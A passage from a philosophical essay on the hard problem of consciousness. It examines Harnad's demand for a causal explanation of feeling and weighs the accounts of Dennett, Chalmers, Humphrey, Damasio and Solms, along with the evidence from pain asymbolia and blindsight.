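Dennett's last comparison was "cutism", his joke about adding cuteness to physics. The cutist can imagine someone who behaves exactly as if cute without being cute. Chalmers replied that there are only two things to explain: how cute people look and behave, and our experience of them as cute. Dennett thought cutism was even worse than vitalism, because vitalists began with real phenomena such as reproduction, so vitalism "at least had a project". Someone who asks why a pinch hurts also thinks she is starting from a real phenomenon. Unless Dennett can show that she isn't, he has no reason to group her with the cutists.

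### The explanation came first

Dennett later pointed out that it still seems as if the Sun goes round the Earth, and as if living things have some extra spark, but that we have learned not to trust these impressions. Harnad agreed in *Harnad on Dennett on Chalmers on Consciousness*, and said that this was because we have causal explanations of what is really going on, supported by data. Nobody has yet explained how and why we feel, so he thought Dennett was asking people to give up the impression in this case before they had an explanation. He added that if someone produces one, people should certainly be prepared to change their minds, and that he was ready to do so.

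One episode in the history of vitalism does not fit this pattern. In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a whole animal. He concluded that physics and chemistry alone could not be directing the growth. LaPorte notes that few biologists followed him, although nobody could yet explain how embryos develop. In 1983 the biologists Peter and Jean Medawar rejected vitalism while admitting that a full understanding was still far off.

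Biologists therefore gave up Driesch's answer before they had a better one, but they kept asking how an embryo grows, and their successors have explained much of it. Deflationists can use this episode to argue that people should stop believing in non-physical feelings now, without waiting for neuroscientists, but not to argue that people should stop asking why a pinch hurts.

### A question psychologists dropped too soon

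In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson launched behaviourism by telling his colleagues to stop studying consciousness and study behaviour instead. He had good reasons. Psychologists had been training observers to describe their own sensations, and when two laboratories disagreed, each could blame the other's observers. They could not settle, for example, whether people can think without mental images. Watson came to doubt that mental images existed, and suggested that thinking was largely tiny movements in the muscles we use for speech. For several decades most American experimenters did not study imagery.

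Shepard and Metzler's experiment on mental rotation helped bring the subject back in 1971. In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues had people memorise a map of an imaginary island and then picture themselves moving from one landmark to another. The further apart the landmarks were on the map, the longer people took. Zenon Pylyshyn objected that they might just be acting out how long such a journey ought to take.

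Joel Pearson and his colleagues found a test of mental imagery that is harder to fake than a verbal report. If an experimenter shows a green pattern to one of your eyes and a red one to the other, you tend to see only one of them at a time. Someone who has just imagined the green pattern is more likely to see green. In 2018 Rebecca Keogh and Pearson reported that people who say they have no mental images did not show this effect. Introspective reports of the kind Watson had rejected therefore matched an effect that experimenters can measure.

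A deflationist can fairly say that these experiments recovered only what mental images do, and that nobody has measured what it feels like to have them. But the behaviourists did not know which parts of the subject experimenters would recover. They went wrong by treating the lack of a good method as a reason to think there was nothing to study. Irvine, and Dehaene and his colleagues, avoid this mistake when they set feeling aside, because they claim only that scientists cannot study it at present. Someone who goes on to say that there is nothing to find makes the same mistake as the behaviourists.

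### Tests for dropping a question

These cases suggest that, before dropping a question, it is worth checking whether people have the answers they wanted, whether anyone can explain why they kept asking, and whether part of the question has been left, unnoticed, for someone else to answer.

| Question | Do people have the answers they wanted? | Can anyone explain why they went on asking? | Left for someone else to explain |
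|---|---|---|---|
| Does an unheard tree make a sound? | Yes | In outline | The experience of hearing |
| How can matter be alive? | Mostly | Yes, they did not know the chemistry | Consciousness |
| What is heat? | Yes | Yes, they did not know about molecules | How warmth feels |
| Do people think in images? (as of 1913) | No | No | The whole question |
| Why does a pinch hurt? | They say not | In part | Nothing, if the functions are everything |

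Biologists and physicists could leave experience for others to explain, but deflationists about consciousness have to deal with it themselves, by showing that nothing about it is left to explain.

Dennett's reply depends on what people wanted to know. If they wanted to know how a pinch makes them pull away, complain and remember, neuroscientists can tell them more every year. But many people who understand this still say it is not what they asked. The vitalists gave up their claims one at a time, as chemists did what vitalists had said was impossible. Dennett could predict that the next generation will be satisfied with explanations of these functions. But he would need to show that their reasons were good, since the behaviourists' students also lost interest in mental images.

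Illusionists have begun to explain why people keep asking the question, but for now they can only predict that it will go away.

A type-B materialist declines only to explain why a certain brain process *is* the pain. People stopped asking why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens because they knew enough about his life to see that there was only one man. Nobody yet knows enough about any brain process to see, in the same way, that it is a pain. If Papineau is right that we should accept the identity anyway, people may be right to stop asking even though they still want to, which did not happen in any of the precedents.

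## What a causal account of feeling would have to do

Harnad says he will change his mind once someone explains how and why we feel. He has rejected a series of explanations since the 1990s, so it helps to know exactly what he is asking for.

Harnad (2011), in *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining*, distinguishes explaining doing from explaining why any of it is felt. Doing covers everything that people and animals can do, from picking up an apple to talking about it, and everything that neurons do. He expects science to explain doing eventually. He put the essay online and challenged commentators to sketch an explanation of why doing is felt, using any facts they knew or could imagine.

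Harnad counts a great deal as feeling. He thinks, for example, that saying "I've lost a pound" feels different when you mean money than when you mean weight. One commentator, Judith Economos, insisted that wondering whether it will rain next Thursday feels like nothing at all. But Harnad's question does not depend on such cases, because a single feeling, such as the pain of a burnt hand, is enough to raise it.

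### The burnt hand

When someone pulls her hand out of a fire, the natural explanation is that the fire injured her hand, the injury hurt, and the pain made her pull it out. Evolution seems to explain the pain too, since ancestors who did not mind burns would have left fewer descendants.

Harnad goes through the same events and looks for a step that needs the hurting:

1. Heat damages the skin, and nerve endings detect the damage.
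2. Their signals make the arm pull back.
3. The brain stores what caused the damage, so she avoids fires in future.
4. Until the hand heals, she keeps it away from other objects.
5. She tells people what happened.

In principle, biologists could describe and test the machinery behind every step of pulling a hand from a fire without mentioning a feeling. Engineers can already build simple robots that withdraw a damaged limb or learn to do so. Our ancestors needed to get their hands out of the fire, and an arm that pulled back painlessly would have served them just as well. As Harnad (2001) put it in *No Easy Way Out*, the feeling is "functionally superfluous".

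Harnad anticipates the reply that pain draws a person's attention to her injured hand. He asks why that requires feeling, since a machine can also pick one signal out of many and give it priority. If you say that pain motivates her, he asks why she could not simply be disposed to pull her hand away.

Krisztian Gabris suggested in the 2011 forum that pain is a safeguard against the mistakes complicated brains may make. Someone might decide to leave her hand in the fire despite everything evolution has built into her. A robot that made this mistake would register the damage and carry on, but she would feel pain and pull her hand out. Harnad replied that birds that failed to grow wings also left fewer descendants, but nobody supposes that a bird has to feel like growing wings. He added that hearts beat and pupils adjust to the light without anyone wanting them to.

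These examples don't quite answer Gabris's point, because growing wings involves no decision. People can decide to keep a hand in the fire, and Gabris's idea was that feeling has something to do with deciding. Harnad could reply that machines also choose between options, but he would need to show that they can make every kind of choice people make when something hurts.

### Robots that match us

To separate the two tasks, Harnad imagines two robots. The first, a "Turing robot", can do everything an ordinary person can, so well that nobody could tell it from a person even after a lifetime of dealing with it. The second, a "Turing biorobot", also matches the brain on the inside, with the same connections, patterns of activity and chemistry. Anyone who understood how the biorobot worked could explain everything we do. If you asked either robot whether it felt anything, it would answer as you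 would.

Harnad expects these robots to feel, and he finds a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself without feelings about as believable as a copy of the moon without gravity. The difference is that physicists can explain why the copied moon would have gravity. When people tell him that zombies are impossible, he agrees, and adds, "All I am asking is how and why not!"

Harnad's argument is harder to avoid than the zombie argument, which a materialist can block by denying that zombies are possible. It also does not depend on doubts about who has feelings. Even if we somehow learned for certain that the biorobot felt pain, its builders' explanation of how it worked would be the same as before and would still leave out why the robot felt anything. Harnad's own confidence about who feels does not rest on a theory. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a 2026 exchange with two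 chatbots, he writes that he is as sure that language models don't feel as he is that people do, and that his certainty comes from empathy.

### Mind over matter, or nothing

Harnad sees only two possibilities for what feelings do. They might move matter as a force of their own. He calls this telekinesis, because moving a finger by wanting to would then be mind over matter, just like bending a spoon by thought. Physicists know of four fundamental forces and have found no sign of a fifth that comes from minds, and such a force would conflict with the conservation of energy. The other possibility is epiphenomenalism, on which feelings have no effects and are, in his word, "decorative".

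He rejects the first and so is left with the second, which he thinks rules out any explanation. Harnad (2009), in *The Feeling/Functing Problem Is Insoluble*, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. We feel.
2. Feeling is not a force of its own.
3. Ordinary physical causes are enough to explain everything we do.
4. So feeling has no causal role.
5. To explain why we feel, someone would have to say what causal role feeling plays.
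6. So nobody can explain why we feel.

Step 4 does not follow from steps 2 and 3. A key's shape is not a fifth fundamental force either, but it helps to open the lock because it consists in how the key's atoms are arranged. Hurting could have effects in the same way if, as type-B materialists think, it consists in the way certain neurons are active.

Harnad comes close to accepting this. He writes that brain function "causes/constitutes feeling, somehow", and adds that of course it does. Elsewhere, though, in *Correlation vs. Causality*, Harnad (2000) says that people who identify a feeling with its accompanying neural activity are begging the question. He is entitled to ask for reasons to believe the identity, and type-B materialists find it hard to give all the reasons their critics want. But he cannot use the choice between telekinesis and epiphenomenalism to rule the identity out, because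 it is a third possibility.

Step 5 is also doubtful. Blood is red because of the way haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, absorbs light. The redness does nothing for the circulation, but we can explain it completely. In the forum, the philosopher David Rosenthal made the general point that not everything that happens in an organism is useful to it. Harnad replied that he would find it no more satisfying if some states were felt for no reason at all. But there is a reason why blood is red, even though its redness has no use.

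Harnad thinks that how the brain produces feeling is a lesser problem than what feeling does. The example of blood suggests the reverse. If a neuroscientist could show how certain neurons make a hand hurt as clearly as a chemist can show how haemoglobin makes blood red, few people would complain that the pain had no further use, though they might still wonder how we manage to talk about it.

In *The 'Explanatory Gap'*, a forum post, Harnad says the causal wording is his own way of putting Chalmers's problem. But Chalmers would accept a basic law linking some physical process to feeling, even if the feeling had no causal role, whereas Harnad finds such proposals unedifying. When the philosopher Galen Strawson urged him in 2011 to consider that everything physical may be a kind of experience, Harnad answered that this would be like adding a fifth fundamental force that causes nothing.

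### Could any answer pass?

If someone proposes that feeling does X, Harnad asks why X could not happen without being felt, and he can ask this whatever X is. A causal role is something a state does, and he separates feeling from everything a state does, so he knows before hearing any such answer that it will fail.

Humphrey complained that Harnad's position "makes no predictions" and "generates no tests". Harnad replied that he has nothing against functional explanations and will add feelings to one "the minute there is a FUNCTIONAL call for them". By his own reasoning, there can never be a functional call for feelings, because whatever met it would be another function.

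Harnad takes this result as a discovery about feeling. A physiologist can tell you why kidneys exist by describing how they clean the blood and what happens to people whose kidneys fail, and this kind of answer can explain everything about kidneys. Feeling is the only case where it always leaves something unexplained, as you would expect if feeling is real and is not a kind of doing.

Others conclude that Harnad is not really asking for a causal explanation. A man might ask what makes a ten-pound note worth ten pounds, and be told that shops accept it, banks exchange it and people work to get it. If he then asks why people couldn't do all that without the note being worth anything, no fact about what people do could satisfy him, because he assumes that its value is something more than what people do with it. If hurting is related to its functions in the same way that a note's value is related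 to how people treat it, Harnad's question rests on the same mistake.

Harnad would say that we can see that a note's value is a matter of what people do, but we can't see this about pain. That is true, but it repeats Chalmers's point about pain and genes. The new test adds nothing to that point, because it would give the same result whether feeling really differed from doing or Harnad had only assumed that it did.

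Several people in the forum tried to show that the assumption is false. The psychologist Shimon Edelman proposed that feelings are discriminations, meaning the brain's ways of telling one thing from another. On his view, researchers can explain why two shades of red feel different from each other, but someone who asks why red feels the way it does deserves only the answer "Because", just as nobody presses a physicist to explain why electrons have charge. Harnad answered that physicists include charge in their theories because it explains how things move, and that feeling explains nothing of the kind. Edelman's account also needs to answer Harnad's question of whether a toy robot that could only compare round shapes would feel anything, and if not, at what point it would start to as engineers gave it more abilities.

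Rosenthal tried to split feeling into parts, each of which might have an ordinary causal explanation. In experiments with masked pictures, a person's brain can register red while she reports seeing nothing. He concluded that a red quality can occur without consciousness, and that it becomes conscious when the person has a thought that she is in that state. Harnad replied that an unfelt feeling is a contradiction, and that the brain in these experiments merely detects red, as a sensor does. Rosenthal was willing to give up the word "feeling" for the unconscious state, so the contradiction is only verbal. The real difficulty for him is to explain why detecting an injury and having a thought about it should amount to pain.

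Whichever side is right, scientists can ask why some brain processes are felt and others are not, because they can study both kinds and compare them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggested looking for brain activity that would account for particular features of experience. For example, each experience is a single whole and also one of a vast number you might have had instead, and some patterns of neural activity are likewise both highly unified and highly varied. Harnad thinks such work does nothing to solve the hard problem. He grants that scientists may one day predict every feeling perfectly, and compares this to perfect weather forecasting without any theory of the weather. But if forecasters could predict storms unlike any on record, we would suspect they had understood something about storms.

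### A squirm that stays in the brain

Humphrey published his own account in 2000 as "How to Solve the Mind-Body Problem", and Harnad went through it almost line by line. It begins with a simple animal and follows its descendants:

1. Whatever touches the animal's surface makes it respond, in a different way for each kind of stimulus. When red light falls on it, it "wriggles redly".
2. As its life becomes more complicated, it helps the animal to know what is happening to it. It finds out by monitoring the commands that it sends out for its own wriggles.
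3. Its descendants no longer need to wriggle, but they still need the information. So the commands stop short of the skin and circulate within the brain.
4. Because the circuits are now so short, the signals loop back on themselves and keep themselves going.

On Humphrey's account, when someone pinches you, your pain is something you do. It evolved from a squirming response that no longer reaches your skin, and he prefers to say that you are "paining" rather than in pain.

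Humphrey's *In Reply*, his answer to his critics, also explains what sensation is for. He distinguishes it from perception, which tells an animal about the world outside. Perception relies on memory and guesswork, and an animal might lose track of what is actually happening if nothing marked some of its guesses as being about here and now. Sensation does this, and so provides a check on perception.

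If sensation and perception are separate, brain damage should be able to destroy one and spare the other. Humphrey cites people who experience colours as vividly as ever but can no longer judge what colour an object is. In blindsight, the damage destroys sensation and spares perception. Humphrey also expects perception without sensation not to feel like seeing, hearing or touching. One patient who had lost all feeling in an arm could still tell where someone was touching it, but when researchers asked how he knew, he sometimes said he had smelled it and sometimes said he had heard it.

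Humphrey later added an explanation of when feeling evolved. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Did Warm-Bloodedness Pave the Path to Sentience?*, he suggests that faster nerves in warm-blooded animals effectively shortened the loops, though he offers no detailed neural model. Closer to Truth's *Humphrey's Mental Representations and Brain Attractors* reports his resulting hunch that only mammals and birds feel anything. *Only mammals and birds are sentient*, a post about his 2022 book, explains that he places visual sensation in the cortex and visual perception in an older part of the midbrain. On this view, a frog can see a fly well enough to catch it but has no visual sensations, and pinching the frog does not hurt it.

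Harnad thinks every step leaves open why anything is felt. In step 2, he asks why monitoring one's own commands has to be felt, since thermostats monitor things too. Humphrey also writes that organisms must evolve the ability to respond to bad things "with an ow", but Harnad objects that they only needed to recoil. He says he could easily build the loops in step 4 himself, and he sees no reason to think they would feel anything.

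Humphrey answers that feeling consists in being the author of such a response, though he admits that he has not yet given a proper account of authorship. Even with that account, the evolutionary story would not establish that feeling and authorship are identical. It explains how animals might have come to have these circuits and why the circuits are useful, but someone who accepts all of it can still wonder whether activity in the circuits is painful.

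Humphrey would regard that person as asking for too much. He illustrates this with a scene from Michael Frayn's novel *The Tin Men*, in which Macintosh programs computers to pray. A colleague objects that a human being would mean the prayer. Macintosh replies that we find out whether someone means a prayer by checking whether he grins as he says it or passes notes about lunch. If the computer passes every test of this sort, what other test is there? This is a good reply if the question is what other people can check. But a man can kneel with a straight face and know his mind is on lunch, and critics think a person in pain also knows something that does not depend on how she does in anyone's tests.

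### Feeling as a way of looking after the body

In his 1999 book *The Feeling of What Happens*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio uses "emotion" to mean bodily changes that other people could in principle observe, such as a racing heart. He argues that feelings arise when the brain maps these changes and registers that they are happening to its owner. His evidence comes partly from patients who lose some or all awareness in comas or epileptic seizures. His account predicts that damage to the regions that map the body will weaken or abolish feeling.

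He also took part in an experiment that seems to show feelings affecting choices. In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues asked people to draw cards from four decks, two of which paid well at first but lost money in the long run. Before healthy players could say what was wrong with these two decks, they began to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to draw from them. Players with damage low in the front of the brain did not sweat in advance and kept choosing badly, some even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

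The experiment suggests that bodily reactions guide choices. But sweating is a bodily response, and the healthy players began sweating before they could explain anything, so they may not have felt it. Harnad could accept the result and still ask why the guidance ever needs to be felt.

In his review of Damasio's book, Harnad complains that its most basic emotions are either mere movements, which explain nothing about feeling, or "unfelt feelings", which are a contradiction in terms. The second half of the complaint is unfair, because Damasio can call an emotion unfelt in the sense that someone can blush without noticing. The first half is a good objection. Damasio describes how feeling develops from bare wakefulness to a philosopher's reflections on his own mind, but, as Harnad points out, Damasio skips the first transition, from no feeling to some.

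The neuropsychologist Mark Solms tries to explain what that transition is for. Humphrey quotes him arguing in 1997 that pleasure and unpleasure are felt qualities in their own right, as basic as colours and sounds. Solms has since come to think that all consciousness arises from pleasure and unpleasure.

Solms's account depends on the body's needs. A body has to keep its temperature, its oxygen and much else within narrow limits, and reflexes do most of this without your noticing, as when you breathe. But if the room fills with smoke, you feel that you are suffocating, and you may not have learned which way to run. You have to try something and find out quickly whether it is helping. Solms thinks you find out by feeling better or worse. Drinking cannot make up for a lack of air, so the brain must keep the need for water apart from the need for air, and this is why thirst feels different from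 suffocation.

Solms locates the source of feeling in the upper brainstem, where the brain ranks its needs. This fits the evidence that damage to a small area there can cause a coma, and that children born with almost no cortex may still smile, laugh and fuss. Other vertebrates have similar brainstems, so on his account a frog probably feels a pinch. He and Humphrey disagree about frogs, but both have to argue from what animals do and how their brains work.

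Harnad's question is about the step where the suffocating person feels worse. A machine could track oxygen and water separately, prioritize whichever was more urgent, try new actions and repeat those that worked. Harnad told Gabris that programmers can already simulate learning and its benefits in unfeeling machines. Solms answers that a feeling nobody feels is not a feeling, and that to register your own needs from your own point of view is to feel them. Harnad agrees with the first claim, but the second is another identity claim.

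Solms does better on the narrower question of why some processes are felt and others are not. His account explains why you feel your breathing in a smoky room but not at your desk, and it predicts that other automatic processes will become felt when routine fails and you have to choose. A possible counterexample is someone with a kidney stone who has already called an ambulance and has nothing left to decide, but is in as much pain as before. Solms could reply that the pain signals a problem in her body, which calling the ambulance has not fixed.

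### Taking the feeling away

The direct way to find out what feeling does would be to remove it and see what changes. Two rare conditions seem to come close to this.

People with pain asymbolia say they feel pain but do not seem to mind it. In 1988 the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues described six such patients. They could still recognise a painful stimulus, but they reacted to it little or not at all, and they did not react normally to threatening gestures. All of them had damage to the insula, a region folded inside the surface of the brain. The philosopher Nikola Grahek used the condition to argue that an ordinary pain has at least two parts, the sensation and its awfulness, and that these patients have only the sensation.

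If he is right, people stop protecting themselves when pain stops being awful, so the awfulness seems to make them pull away. But the patients also had brain damage, which may have disconnected the areas that register an injury from the areas that organise a response to it. That alone would explain why they did not pull away, whether or not the awfulness had any effect of its own.

Blindsight seems to show the opposite, because people who report no visual experience can still use their eyes. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues reported that a man whose strokes had destroyed his visual cortex on both sides could walk down a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything. Humphrey spent years studying Helen, a monkey whose primary visual cortex had been surgically removed. She learned to find her way around so well that an observer would have thought her sight almost normal. But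 she seems not to have known that she was seeing. After learning to reach for a flashing light, she reached for a clicking loudspeaker just as readily, and when the two were close together she sometimes reached between them.

Harnad thinks blindsight makes the hard problem worse, because if people can detect things without seeing them, it is unclear why seeing feels like anything. Others point out that blindsight patients rarely use their remaining vision unless someone asks them to guess, which might mean that visual experience normally prompts us to act. Neither argument settles much, because the patients have lost a large piece of the brain along with the experience. Researchers also disagree about how much experience the patients have lost. Harnad thinks some may be guided by the felt movement of their eyes, and Humphrey suggests they may feel a readiness to reach for the object.

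The main difficulty, which larger studies would not remove, is that nobody can take away a feeling and leave the brain as it was, if feelings go with states of the brain, as Harnad, Chalmers and nearly all materialists accept. Suppose a surgeon could remove only the hurting from a burnt hand. The patient's neurons would fire exactly as before, her arm would pull back, and she would still say that her hand hurt. No experiment could show that the surgeon had succeeded, because she would be a zombie with respect to that hand.

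No experiment can show what feeling does apart from what the brain does. Harnad infers from this that feeling does nothing, but we don't infer that a key's shape plays no part in opening a lock just because nobody can change the shape without moving metal. Experiments can show which brain process goes with awful pain, and whether that process causes people who have it to behave as they do. If hurting is that process, the experiments will also show what hurting does.

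### What each side would accept

Any satisfactory account should predict which processes people will report feeling, including in cases nobody has studied. It should also explain why a burn feels different from an itch and how people come to talk about them, without adding forces that physicists would already have detected. The two sides disagree about what else it should do.

| Whose standard | What the account must deliver | When they would stop asking |
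|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Something that a brain process can do only if it is felt | Never, if his own argument is right |
| Chalmers | Basic laws that link physical processes with feelings | When the laws are simple and fit what people report |
| Type-B materialists | Good evidence that a particular brain process is the pain | When the evidence has ruled out rival processes |
| Dennett, and Humphrey in 2000 | A mechanism for everything that distinguishes a person in pain from one who is not | When the mechanism accounts for all they do and say |
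| Illusionists | A mechanism that makes people judge that pain has a feel | When it explains those judgements by the reasons people actually have for them |
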